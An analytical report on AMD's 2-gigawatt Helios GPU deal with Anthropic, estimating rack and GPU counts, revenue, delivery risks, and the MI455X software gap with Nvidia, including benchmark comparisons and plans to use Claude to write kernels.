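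AMD and Nvidia have both changed their bandwidth figures, so many older articles are out of date. AMD raised its figure for the MI455X from 19.6 TB/s, given in an earlier brochure, to 23.3 TB/s. Nvidia lowered some of its figures in the autumn, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, from the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus, reports that Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU and the rack's scale-up bandwidth from 260 to 216 TB/s, but raised the scale-out bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s.

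These changes affect the claims that AMD (2026) made at the launch. AMD's lead in memory bandwidth has grown from 6% to about 20%, and the racks no longer have equal scale-up bandwidth. But its lead in scale-out bandwidth has shrunk from 50% to about a third. AMD's web page for Helios, *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, still lists it as over 50%.

At the launch, AMD claimed that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar. That claim was weaker evidence than the specifications above because AMD based it on estimated speeds and projected rental prices. In November, AMD published a measurement from its own laboratory, where the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on the model DeepSeek-R1.

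Nvidia's cut also casts some doubt on the bandwidth reported for a newer AMD chip, the MI450X. AMD added this version for Helios racks on 12 November, with 288 GB of memory in eight stacks. Peddie reports that it matches the MI455X's calculation speed and its 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth. Because the MI455X has 12 stacks, each of the MI450X's eight would have to run 50% faster, which is faster even than Nvidia originally planned for Rubin's eight stacks. AMD has given no price or delivery date for the MI450X. Less memory should make it cheaper, and the deal's title would probably allow Anthropic to take some, but each chip would have no more memory than Nvidia's GPUs.

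## How much hardware two gigawatts is and when it is due

Two gigawatts would run about 6,500 Helios racks, or 470,000 MI455X GPUs, assuming that a fifth of the power goes to cooling and other overhead. Under other reasonable assumptions, the order could be from 410,000 to 640,000 GPUs. AMD would probably earn $20 billion to $40 billion from it. Anthropic had its first Helios racks running in November 2026, but most of the first gigawatt is unlikely to arrive before the second half of 2027.

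### From gigawatts to GPUs

A Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts depending on the workload, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* has a matching figure from AMD, which says the cooling system has to remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat. (Practically all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so the two should agree.)

A data center needs power for other things too. Pumps and fans use some, transformers waste some, and the racks need storage and network switches around them. How much this comes to depends on the building and the climate. Twenty percent of the site's power is a fair assumption for a new liquid-cooled data center, and 10% to 30% should cover most sites. For the full order, the calculation is then:

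1. Two gigawatts less 20% leaves 1.6 gigawatts, or 1.6 million kilowatts, for the racks.
2. Dividing by 245 kilowatts gives about 6,500 racks. The higher power figure is the safer one to use, because a site has to be able to supply every rack at full load.
3. Multiplying by 72 gives about 470,000 GPUs.

| What the 2 gigawatts covers | Power left for racks | Power per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
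| Whole site, 30% overhead | 1.4 GW | 245 kW | 5,700 | 410,000 |
| Whole site, 20% overhead | 1.6 GW | 245 kW | 6,500 | 470,000 |
| Whole site, 10% overhead | 1.8 GW | 225 kW | 8,000 | 576,000 |
| Racks only | 2.0 GW | 225 kW | 8,900 | 640,000 |

The biggest uncertainty is whether AMD's 2 gigawatts includes cooling. All four rows assume that Anthropic's racks match AMD's reference design. Assuming 20% overhead, the first gigawatt is about 3,300 racks and 235,000 GPUs.

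Some estimates from before the launch are much higher. In February, The Next Platform's *Some More Game Theory, This Time On The AMD-Meta Platforms Deal* (2026) put a gigawatt at 500,000 to 600,000 GPUs. Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, had calculated that OpenAI's 6 gigawatts would take 3.5 million to 5 million GPUs, according to Fierce Network's *AMD zeros in on data center growth with 6 GW OpenAI deal*. That is roughly 580,000 to 830,000 per gigawatt.

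These estimates are too high for Helios. At 500,000 GPUs per gigawatt, each GPU would have 2 kilowatts to cover itself and its share of the processors, switches and cooling. The MI455X alone draws more than that, and a full rack at peak load uses 3.4 kilowatts per GPU before any overhead. The estimates would suit older hardware better. Colossus 1, the SpaceX data center that Anthropic rents, has more than 300 megawatts for more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Converge Digest (2026). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. For Anthropic's order, the early estimates give at least a million GPUs, about twice the likely number.

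The AMD order is more than six times the size of Colossus 1 in power but only about twice its size in GPUs, because each new GPU uses more power. Each one also does far more work, so comparing GPU counts can understate the difference in computing capacity.

### Twice the largest data center

The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by the research group Epoch AI. If 1.6 of Anthropic's 2 gigawatts reaches the computers, the full order would be about 1.7 times as large as Colossus 2, and the first gigawatt alone would be slightly smaller than Colossus 2.

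Anthropic doesn't need to put all the AMD hardware in one place. Inference splits easily between sites, because each user's request needs only the GPUs that hold one copy of the model. A very large training run is harder to split, because distant sites have to exchange results over slower connections. If Anthropic uses most of the hardware to serve Claude, it could fill several medium-sized data centers instead of waiting for a giant one.

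Each rack is 1.2 meters wide, so 6,500 of them side by side would form a row almost 8 kilometers long. AMD specifies 385 liters of coolant per minute for each rack. Together they would circulate about 2.5 million liters per minute, the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

### What AMD earns per gigawatt

AMD has given only a rough figure for its revenue per gigawatt. On the February call about the Meta deal, finance chief Jean Hu said the deal would bring "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt", according to AMD's transcript (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reported that Su also spoke of double-digit billions but declined to be more specific. Both were speaking about Meta, which is getting a customized version of the GPU, so Anthropic's price could differ.

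Analysts at Wolfe Research estimated the Meta deal at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, according to Neowin's *AMD lands massive 100+ billion GPU deal with Meta*. At about 3,300 racks per gigawatt, that works out to $4.6 million to $6.1 million per rack, or $64,000 to $85,000 per GPU. The per-GPU figures include each GPU's share of the CPUs, networking and everything else AMD supplies.

The Next Platform assumed a lower price of $35,000 for the GPU itself. Its total of about $19 billion per gigawatt seems to support Wolfe's estimate, but only because it assumed too many GPUs, 550,000 per gigawatt. With 235,000 GPUs, the same price gives about $8 billion, and AMD would need to earn at least another $2 billion from the rest of the rack to reach double-digit billions. That is possible, so $35,000 may still be about right for the GPU.

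A range of $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt allows for all of this. The lower end is the minimum consistent with Hu's statement, and her word "significant" suggests that she meant more. For 2 gigawatts, AMD's revenue would be $20 billion to $40 billion. This agrees with the "tens of billions" in the July headlines, but that phrase is broad enough to fit almost any estimate. AMD's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $13.4 billion, so even $20 billion would equal about one and a half quarters of revenue at that rate.

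### The full cost of a gigawatt

The building and the equipment that AMD doesn't supply add to the cost. The Next Platform estimated that all the computing equipment, including storage and networking, would cost $35 billion per gigawatt. Facilities, power and cooling would be extra, and it gave no total that included them. The $35 billion figure assumes the same high GPU count, and scaling it down to 235,000 GPUs gives about $15 billion.

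A data center's building, electrical equipment and cooling cost $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt by a common rule of thumb. Adding the computing equipment makes the total $25 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50 billion to $100 billion for the whole order. The upper end is probably too high because it uses the original figure of $35 billion per gigawatt for that equipment. Anthropic won't have to pay this all at once, since it plans to rent some of the racks and lease data centers from partners.

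Electricity costs a small fraction of what the hardware and building cost. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $530 million at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $2.6 billion over five years. Getting a power connection at all is harder than paying for the electricity, and Anthropic could afford to pay twice the usual price if this got the GPUs running a few months earlier.

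### The dispute over delays

SemiAnalysis cast doubt on AMD's schedule in February 2026. It expected engineering samples and a small number of Helios systems in the second half of 2026, but it expected manufacturing delays to push mass production and the first "production tokens" (output from racks in regular service) to the second quarter of 2027, as quoted by The Next Platform (2026). According to Wccftech, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis attributed the delay to trouble with N2, the TSMC process used to make the parts of the GPU that do the calculations.

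AMD denied the reported MI455X delay within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*. Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president for software development, wrote "Right on target for H2 2026" after a two-letter expletive, according to HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total*. The Next Platform was puzzled by the report because AMD had mentioned no delay in its quarterly results a few weeks earlier, and a listed company can get into trouble for hiding one of this size.

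The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because SemiAnalysis also expected some Helios systems in the second half of 2026. AMD could meet its target by shipping a few racks in December and still be late with mass production. Su was more careful than Elangovan. According to ABI Research, she warned around the time of the Meta announcement that tight supply chains could affect the timeline.

In July, Shan and colleagues still described a "Production Ramp Hell" for the MI455X and Helios. According to GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year*, Su said on the 4 August results call that Helios was in production and that the first shipments were on track to begin later that quarter, which would end in late September.

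On 3 November, Su told analysts that AMD had met this target. She said that it had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter, that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online, and that customers were running their latest models on the racks (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Peddie's date of early November for the first rack shipments seems inconsistent with this, since these five customers must have received their racks earlier. Peddie may have meant racks from manufacturers such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which Su expected to begin shipping in the fourth quarter.

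If Su's account is accurate, AMD was right about the second half of 2026. It is still unclear whether SemiAnalysis was right about mass production. Su didn't say how many racks the customers had, and Meta was still testing its early systems, according to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*.

AMD's data center revenue rose by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters. If Helios hardware had brought in all of that increase, at $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, AMD would have shipped roughly 90 to 180 megawatts of it. The real amount was probably smaller because sales of server CPUs also grew strongly, though it could be larger if sales of older GPUs fell. Shipments on that scale are large by ordinary standards, so "in volume" is fair, but they are a small fraction of what AMD has promised its customers.

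### AMD's forecast for 2027

AMD expects growth to speed up as it ships more racks. It forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, about 66% more than a year earlier (杨, 2026, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*). That would be the first time AMD outsold Intel (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*).

| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Data center share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
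| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.5 billion | 50% | 58% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.4 billion | 45% | 64% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | About $17 billion | About 66% | – |
| 2027 (forecast) | About $94 billion or more | More than 80% | About 80% or more |

The $94 billion is calculated from AMD's results and forecasts, not a figure AMD gave. AMD's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 and its forecast for the fourth add up to about $52 billion, and Su expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. 박 reported that Su expects about 80% of 2027 revenue to come from data centers, while EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026) reported that the share would exceed 80%. Either way, AMD's data center business would bring in at least $75 billion in 2027, more than the whole company's revenue in 2026.

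In August, Su expected server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027. By November, she expected it to double, and AI revenue to grow faster than she had forecast in August.

In the third quarter, AMD's operating income rose 42% from the previous quarter but its net income rose only 6%, partly because it recorded a $1.1 billion change in the value of its liabilities for warrants it gave to customers (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). Adjusted net income, which leaves this item out, rose 26%, faster than revenue. AMD expects its adjusted gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter, possibly in part because racks contain many parts that AMD buys from others and can't mark up as much as its own chips.

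On the November call, an analyst asked about what Kovar paraphrased as "roughly 3 gigawatts" of AMD deployments expected in 2027. Su neither confirmed nor corrected the figure in the answer Kovar reported. It may be the sum of the first gigawatt each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Deployment of the first gigawatts for OpenAI and Meta was due to begin in the second half of 2026, so most of those racks could well arrive in 2027.

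Three gigawatts in a year would be a big increase for AMD, at about 9,800 racks, or 27 a day, and an average of 750 megawatts per quarter. Even if Helios accounted for all of AMD's data center growth in the third quarter and all the growth AMD forecasts for the fourth, the company would ship at most 270 to 540 megawatts in the fourth quarter.

The revenue forecast is consistent with 3 gigawatts if each gigawatt sells for up to about $15 billion. If CPUs make up about half of AMD's data center sales, they bring in roughly $17 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. CPU revenue for all of 2026 would be somewhat lower, and if it doubles, it will reach about $30 billion in 2027. That would leave around $45 billion of the $75 billion for AI hardware, or $15 billion for each of the 3 gigawatts. If Wolfe's upper figure of $20 billion per gigawatt is right, AMD will either beat its forecast comfortably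 or ship less than 3 gigawatts. This estimate is rough, because AMD books the revenue from a rack before the customer has it running, but it makes the lower half of the price range more likely.

### From Anthropic's first rack to its first gigawatt

Su said Anthropic had Helios racks online in November, before the 2027 start that AMD announced in July. The two statements are consistent because they describe different scales. One rack uses about 0.03% of a gigawatt, and even 30 racks would use less than 1%.

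With a few early racks, Anthropic's engineers can adapt Claude to the new GPUs, find faults in the rack's network and measure how many users a rack can serve. Fixing a serious problem is much cheaper on a handful of racks than on thousands. The months before the main deployment also give AMD time to correct the design or the software. None of the November accounts mentioned a new date for Anthropic's first gigawatt, so the early racks are probably for testing and not the start of that gigawatt.

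When Anthropic will have most of the capacity depends on the pace of deliveries as well as the start date. If AMD delivers 3 gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic gets a third of it, about nine racks a day, the first gigawatt would take a year. Deployment is due to start in the first half of 2027, so Anthropic would finish that gigawatt between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. Deliveries could go faster if AMD sent most of its later production to Anthropic, but OpenAI and Meta would presumably object.

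The hardware for the second gigawatt could then be a generation behind when it starts running, because AMD plans to launch its next rack, with MI500-series GPUs, in 2027.

### What could hold up delivery

TSMC has to make the silicon and then package it using its CoWoS-L process, which mounts chips and memory close together on a base layer with small silicon bridges between them. StorageReview describes AMD's MI455X as the largest chip ever built this way. Each package holds 12 pieces of silicon and 12 stacks of memory. If each part went in correctly 99.5% of the time and a single failure ruined the package, TSMC would lose about 11% of the packages. AMD hasn't published the real rate, but small improvements in assembly would make a big difference to how many GPUs it can ship.

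High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Anthropic's first gigawatt needs about 2.8 million stacks, and 3 gigawatts for all customers would need about 8.5 million. Asked about this in August, Su said AMD had been working with memory makers for several years to prepare for 2027. AMD may have added the MI450X partly because it uses eight stacks instead of 12, which lets AMD make 50% more GPUs from the same supply.

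In November, Su said AMD had secured the wafers, packaging, memory and other components for much higher output. She had visited TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan the month before, and said afterwards that AMD would increase its supply substantially in 2027 (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). Su has good reason to sound confident in front of investors, but AMD has backed up her claims with billions of dollars in purchase commitments.

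Assembling the racks is another possible bottleneck, and AMD has less experience with it than with chips. According to StorageReview, each tray weighs about 77 kilograms, and a technician has to press a switch tray in with about 310 kilograms of force to seat its 1,728 pairs of connections. A bad connection can be hard to find among the thousands of links in a rack. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are starting to ship their own racks, which adds capacity, though each manufacturer will have to learn how to build them.

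An older air-cooled data center can't take a 245-kilowatt rack without major changes, so most of Anthropic's racks will need new or rebuilt halls with liquid cooling. In July, AMD and Anthropic were still looking for sites. By November, Su sounded much surer, saying that AMD had good visibility into the land and power for 2027 and that "we know where the GPUs are going". She was talking about AMD's customers in general and named no sites.

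Su's answer is reassuring about planning, but builders can finish a known site late, and a utility can take longer than expected to connect it. The analyst had also asked whether customers would have the financing. In Kovar's account, Su expressed confidence in AMD's competitiveness and then talked about sites, so it remains unclear whether every customer can pay. If a customer runs short of money or its building is late, AMD could send the racks to another customer, and Anthropic might get some of its hardware sooner.

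A shortage of racks could delay Anthropic's deliveries, because other customers are ahead of it. According to AMD, OpenAI expects to start bringing Helios racks online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to speed up throughout 2027. Meta's deliveries were also due to start in 2026, and The Next Platform expected it to sign for more capacity in stages from 2027. Microsoft wants large numbers of racks too, although Morningstar suspected that part of its order overlaps with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use Microsoft's cloud. AMD hasn't explained how it would divide a limited supply. If it serves the earlier contracts first, a production delay of a few months could mean that Anthropic has only a small deployment in June 2027 and receives most of the first gigawatt in 2028.

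## AMD's software and its gap with Nvidia's

The MI455X has better specifications than Nvidia's Rubin, but how close a program comes to the rated performance depends on software. In 2026 tests of workloads that fit in one server, AMD's previous GPU, the MI355X, roughly matched equivalent Nvidia GPUs. It often fell well behind when many GPUs had to work together using the methods of the leading AI labs. Anthropic can close some of this gap because it writes its own low-level code, but it also relies on those methods more than an ordinary buyer does.

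### How a fast chip can run slowly

Nvidia's GPUs have this problem too. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of GLM-5, a Chinese model, on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. The server can read 64 TB of memory per second, and in FP4 it has to read about 21 GB of parameters for each token. A single user should therefore get up to about 3,000 tokens per second, but the best result with conventional software was 256.

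Most of the loss comes from the way GPUs run kernels, the small programs that each do one operation. Conventional software launches thousands of them one after another. Each takes time to start and finish, and writes intermediate results to memory for the next one to read. TileRT, a program that merges all this work into one long-running kernel, reached 494 tokens per second on eight B200s, even though it used FP8, which needs twice as much data per token. But TileRT can serve only one user at a time.

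A badly written kernel can waste much more. Suppose an MI455X multiplies two 8,192-by-8,192 tables of FP8 numbers. That takes about 1.1 trillion operations, or 55 microseconds at AMD's peak speed. A simple kernel would read a whole row and a whole column from memory for each of the 67 million entries in the result. Reading that 1.1 TB takes 47 milliseconds at full memory bandwidth, more than 800 times as long as the arithmetic. Caches on the chip would recover some of that time. A good kernel copies blocks of both tables into fast memory beside the arithmetic units and uses each number hundreds of times before fetching the next block. The best block size depends on the chip, the number format and the shape of the tables, so engineers have to tune kernels for each combination.

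### From a line of code to the GPU

Most developers never write a kernel. They write their models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, where multiplying two tables takes one line of Python, `y = x @ w`. Several layers of software then turn that line into work for the GPU:

1. The framework checks the size and number format of the tables and which kind of chip holds them.
2. It picks a ready-made kernel from a library, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS or AMD's hipBLASLt, or has a compiler generate one. PyTorch's compiler usually writes kernels in Triton, a language from OpenAI that works on both companies' GPUs. JAX uses a compiler called XLA, which can merge several operations into one kernel.
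3. Unless the kernel came ready-made, another compiler translates it into machine instructions for one particular generation of GPU.
4. The runtime and driver put the kernel in the GPU's queue, along with the memory addresses of the tables.
5. The GPU divides the result into blocks, which its processing units calculate in parallel and write to memory.

CUDA is Nvidia's software for steps 2 to 4, and ROCm is AMD's. Each includes compilers, a runtime, a language for writing kernels (AMD's, HIP, closely resembles Nvidia's) and libraries, including one for exchanging data between GPUs. To serve a large model, companies usually add an engine that runs on top of the framework, groups users' requests and manages the KV cache. The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang run on both AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, while TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's own engine.

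A developer who stays within PyTorch can often switch to AMD without changing the model's code. But the same code then runs different kernels, and the program may slow down or stop if nobody has written good ones for AMD's GPUs.

### What the gap consists of

New models often need new kernels, and Nvidia's GPUs tend to get good ones first. AMD also has to replace many of its existing kernels, because the MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X. For example, it runs threads in groups of 32 instead of 64. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, by contrast, use instructions very similar to those of the previous generation. In July, Shan and colleagues found that PyTorch's support for the MI455X was still inactive in every released version and that several of the most valuable kernels were missing. AMD's engineers had proposed well over a hundred changes for the new chip since spring,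 so the software may have changed a lot since then. The new design could eventually make AMD's job easier, because it works much like Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which kernel programmers know well.

Communication between GPUs was the bigger weakness. The leading labs combine two methods to serve large models cheaply:

- **Disaggregated serving** uses one group of GPUs to process prompts (prefill) and another to generate answers (decode), so that long prompts don't interrupt answers in progress. The first group has to send the KV cache to the second. Shan and colleagues estimate about 290 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to the model DeepSeek-R1. At the 341 gigabits per second that AMD measured between two MI355X servers, this would take about 7 milliseconds.
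- **Wide expert parallelism** spreads a mixture-of-experts model over many GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer, so eight GPUs hold 32 each, but 64 GPUs hold only four each. That leaves more memory for users' conversations. The price is more traffic between GPUs.

Open software for Nvidia's GPUs has combined these methods since early 2024. AMD published its first recipe for doing so in January 2026. AMD's optimizations often worked well alone but became slow or failed when combined, a problem that *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) calls a "composability" crisis. By July, AMD had several combinations working, but only for particular models and set-ups. The plan for AMD's main communication library depended on five or six engineers.

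Speed tests can miss reliability problems. Until AMD fixed a fault in March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored almost zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when run in one configuration across several MI355X servers. It scored over 95% in a simpler set-up. A different fault made the model write fluent but wrong answers. AMD patched the worst of it in June, but accuracy with 64 requests at once was still about 80% instead of 94%, and AMD had declined to prioritize a fix. Faults like these are worse than a crash because an operator may not notice them.

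Automated tests should catch such faults before release, but running them requires GPUs. AMD's engineers were trying to reach 90% of Nvidia's coverage in vLLM's mandatory tests by late July, but managers set them back by moving the engineers' machines to other work. Shan and colleagues estimated that AMD had less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable GPU capacity for internal development.

The last part of the gap is that many developers have years of CUDA code and know how to debug it. Tools can translate much of that code into HIP, but code tuned for an Nvidia GPU may run slowly on an AMD one. Constantin calls AMD's software the primary reason AI developers default to Nvidia even when AMD's specifications are competitive.

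This advantage is shrinking as developers move to shared tools. AMD used to maintain its own copy of NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving KV caches between GPUs. Nvidia accepted AMD's changes into the original in June 2026, so both companies' customers can now use the same library. Triton also works on both companies' GPUs, and AMD is working with OpenAI to use it to run GPT models on the MI455X. AI-written kernels could narrow the gap further.

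### How the MI355X compares with Nvidia's GPUs

Inference tests measure both how many tokens a GPU produces in total and how fast each user receives them, and operators have to trade one against the other. In one set-up that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200. Chipmakers can therefore choose from a wide range of settings to find one that makes their product look good.

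MLPerf, an industry benchmark, limits this with common rules, although companies run the tests themselves. Its closed division requires everyone to use the same model in the same way, while its open division allows changes. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* describes the 2025 round that included the company's first FP4 results for the MI355X. Those results were in the open division, so they are weak evidence for a comparison with Nvidia.

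AMD did well in a later MLPerf Inference round, version 6.0, according to StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI355X achieves MLPerf Inference v6.0 gains*. AMD reported 100,282 tokens per second on the model Llama 2 70B in the "server" test, where requests arrive over time. Much of the gain over earlier rounds came from FP4, a 4-bit number format. In single-server comparisons, the MI355X matched the total output of Nvidia's B200 when all requests were available at once. It reached 92% of the newer B300's output in that test, 93% in the server test and 104% in the interactive test, which requires faster answers.

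Llama 2 70B dates from 2023 and needs only about 35 GB in FP4, so one GPU can hold a full copy. The result shows that AMD had good kernels for a familiar model, but it provides little evidence about communication between GPUs. In September, AMD submitted results with up to 512 MI355X GPUs in version 6.1 (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*).

SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX benchmark on hardware from both companies. This makes InferenceX more independent than MLPerf, although AMD and Nvidia engineers help tune the software. Its predecessors gave mixed results. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found after six months of tests that the better chip depended on the task.

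Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *InferenceX v2*, testing DeepSeek-R1 with disaggregated serving on AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B200. With both chips running SGLang in FP8, the MI355X was slightly ahead at medium speeds per user and slightly behind at the highest and lowest. Neither used wide expert parallelism in this test. The B200 pulled ahead when it ran TensorRT-LLM instead.

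The MI355X did much worse in FP4. Patel and colleagues also tested multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. When both chips ran SGLang, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the MI355X barely beat the B200, even though only the MI355X used multi-token prediction. When the B200 ran TensorRT-LLM, again without multi-token prediction, it matched the MI355X between about 60 and 120 tokens per second per user and beat it outside that range.

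Part of AMD's disadvantage against Nvidia's racks came from hardware. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage, because operators serve fewer users at once and the work fits in one server. Helios gives AMD a 72-GPU group too, which should close much of the hardware gap once the software can use it.

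AMD disputed how Nvidia used the InferenceX data. In March 2026, Nvidia advertised up to 50 times more tokens per watt for its GB300 rack than for its older Hopper GPUs. The comparison used FP4 with multi-token prediction for the GB300 and FP8 for Hopper. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) argued that in the same operating modes the MI355X "often delivers comparable or better results" than the GB300 rack. AMD was right that Nvidia mixed gains from hardware with gains from a smaller number format. But customers will use the cheapest format that is accurate enough, and AMD's weak point was running FP4 across many GPUs.

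AMD's results on programming agents, which send very long prompts, ranged from a partial lead over Nvidia to a large deficit. SemiAnalysis tests these workloads by replaying recorded sessions with a median prompt of 140,000 tokens. On the model Kimi K3, the MI355X running AMD's own engine, ATOM, beat Nvidia's GB300 rack in performance per dollar over part of the range tested. On GLM 5.3, at 150 tokens per second per user, Nvidia's GPUs were up to five times cheaper per token. SemiAnalysis said that even free AMD chips would not have closed that gap, presumably because power and the rest of the data center would still have cost more per token.

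The MI355X costs less than Nvidia's B300, so it can be slower and still be good value. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X vs B300* estimates that a very large buyer pays $1.50 an hour to own and run an MI355X and $2.26 for a B300. At those prices, the AMD chip matches the B300's output per dollar at about two-thirds of its speed. If AMD's MLPerf figures hold up in practice, the MI355X would produce about 40% to 55% more tokens per dollar than the B300 on Llama 2 70B.

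### Gains from software alone

The MI355X has become much faster since its launch without any change to the chip. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* attributes the chip's gain on the model Qwen3.5 to three kernel updates and to splitting the model over two or four GPUs instead of eight. AMD (2026) reported the largest gain, on DeepSeek V4, using InferenceX data.

| Model on the MI355X | Period | Improvement | Reported by |
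|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, FP4 | December 2025 to January 2026 | Up to 2 times the output | Patel and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5, FP4 | Under 30 days, by March 2026 | Up to 18 times the speed per user | Shan and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 | February to May 2026 | From 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second per GPU | SemiAnalysis |
| DeepSeek V4 | Under a month, by June 2026 | More than 100 times the output | AMD |

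These gains reflect well on AMD's engineers, but they also show how poor the original software was. A 100-fold improvement means the GPU first ran DeepSeek V4 at less than 1% of the speed it later reached. Nvidia's B200 also doubled its output at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, but the older H200 barely changed on one set-up because it was already close to its limit. The delay matters to buyers as well as the final speed, because a company that adopts each new open model on release day may have to run it slowly on AMD GPUs for the first few weeks.

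### The first MI455X result

In October 2026, AMD measured 21,333 tokens per second per GPU in its laboratory. It ran DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf's "offline" set-up, where all requests are available from the start and only total output counts. According to Peddie, AMD compared this with Nvidia's official version 6.1 result for the Vera Rubin rack and claimed a lead of up to 30%. A 30% lead would put Rubin at about 16,400 tokens per second per GPU.

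AMD did not submit its result to MLPerf, and the offline test doesn't measure how quickly each user gets an answer. Rubin's figure came from its first MLPerf round, so Nvidia will probably improve it. AMD's result is still better evidence than its modeled comparisons in July. The claimed lead is larger than AMD's advantage in peak FP4 speed (15%) or memory bandwidth (20%). If the two tests are comparable, AMD's software for this one model was at least as good as Nvidia's at the time, although the MI455X's extra memory may also have contributed to the lead.

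No independent MI455X result seems to have appeared by early December. SemiAnalysis wrote in August that AMD had committed to testing a 72-GPU MI455X system with InferenceX before the end of 2026, and that Nvidia had promised verifiable Rubin results.

### Whether the gap matters less to Anthropic

Anthropic needs good kernels only for its own models, whereas a cloud company's customers may want to run hundreds of different ones. Anthropic also has its own inference software, so it doesn't need much of vLLM or SGLang, where many of AMD's known faults are. Most of AMD's kernels and its compiler are open source, which lets Anthropic's engineers find and fix problems without waiting for AMD. They already write code for chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

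The order is large enough to make work on improving the software worthwhile. If the full 2 gigawatts costs $20 billion to $40 billion, software that makes the GPUs 10% faster is worth roughly $2 billion to $4 billion in hardware. A hundred specialists at an assumed $1 million each would cost $100 million a year. For a company with 100 GPUs at about $75,000 each, the same improvement is worth $750,000, which is less than one such specialist's annual pay, so the company has to use AMD's software largely unmodified.

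However, Anthropic needs the features that AMD has found hardest. Patel and colleagues list it among the labs that use disaggregated serving with wide expert parallelism in production. In July, Shan and colleagues found no working version of wide expert parallelism for the MI455X in the public software. Anthropic can write its own, but that code would still depend on AMD's driver, compiler and network firmware, where faults are much harder for a customer to fix. Anthropic's early work on the MI355X will help only partly, because kernels for that chip don't carry over directly to the MI455X.

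Skilled engineers may not be enough for Anthropic, since Microsoft had plenty and still dropped AMD after the MI300X, partly because of poor software. Writing software for another chip also takes time that benchmarks don't measure, and the same engineers could spend it speeding up Claude on the hardware Anthropic already has.

The argument that the gap matters less is stronger for inference than for training. For inference, Anthropic can start with one model on a few racks, compare its answers with those from other chips, and move users over only when the answers match. Training, which none of these benchmarks measured, needs additional kernels and reliable communication across many racks, and a small numerical fault could spoil weeks of work before anyone noticed. Anthropic could avoid most of that risk by using its first AMD racks only to serve Claude.

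## Using Claude to write AMD's software

AMD and Anthropic plan to use Claude to improve the software for AMD's GPUs. AI agents can already make many individual kernels two or three times as fast, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had done up to a year's work on the MI355X in about three days. But Nvidia can use the same agents, and there is much less evidence that agents can fix AMD's bigger weakness, which is in getting many GPUs to work together reliably.

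### Three promises

In its July release, AMD made three separate promises about Claude:

- The companies' engineers will use it to optimize workloads for Instinct GPUs. Serving one of Anthropic's own models is such a workload, so Anthropic should benefit first.
- They will also use it to speed up the development of ROCm, which would help AMD's other customers too.
- AMD will adopt Claude across its engineering and product development teams. Some of these teams design chips, so this covers work that has nothing to do with ROCm.

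AMD gave no targets, deadlines or staff numbers for any of this, which makes progress hard to judge from outside.

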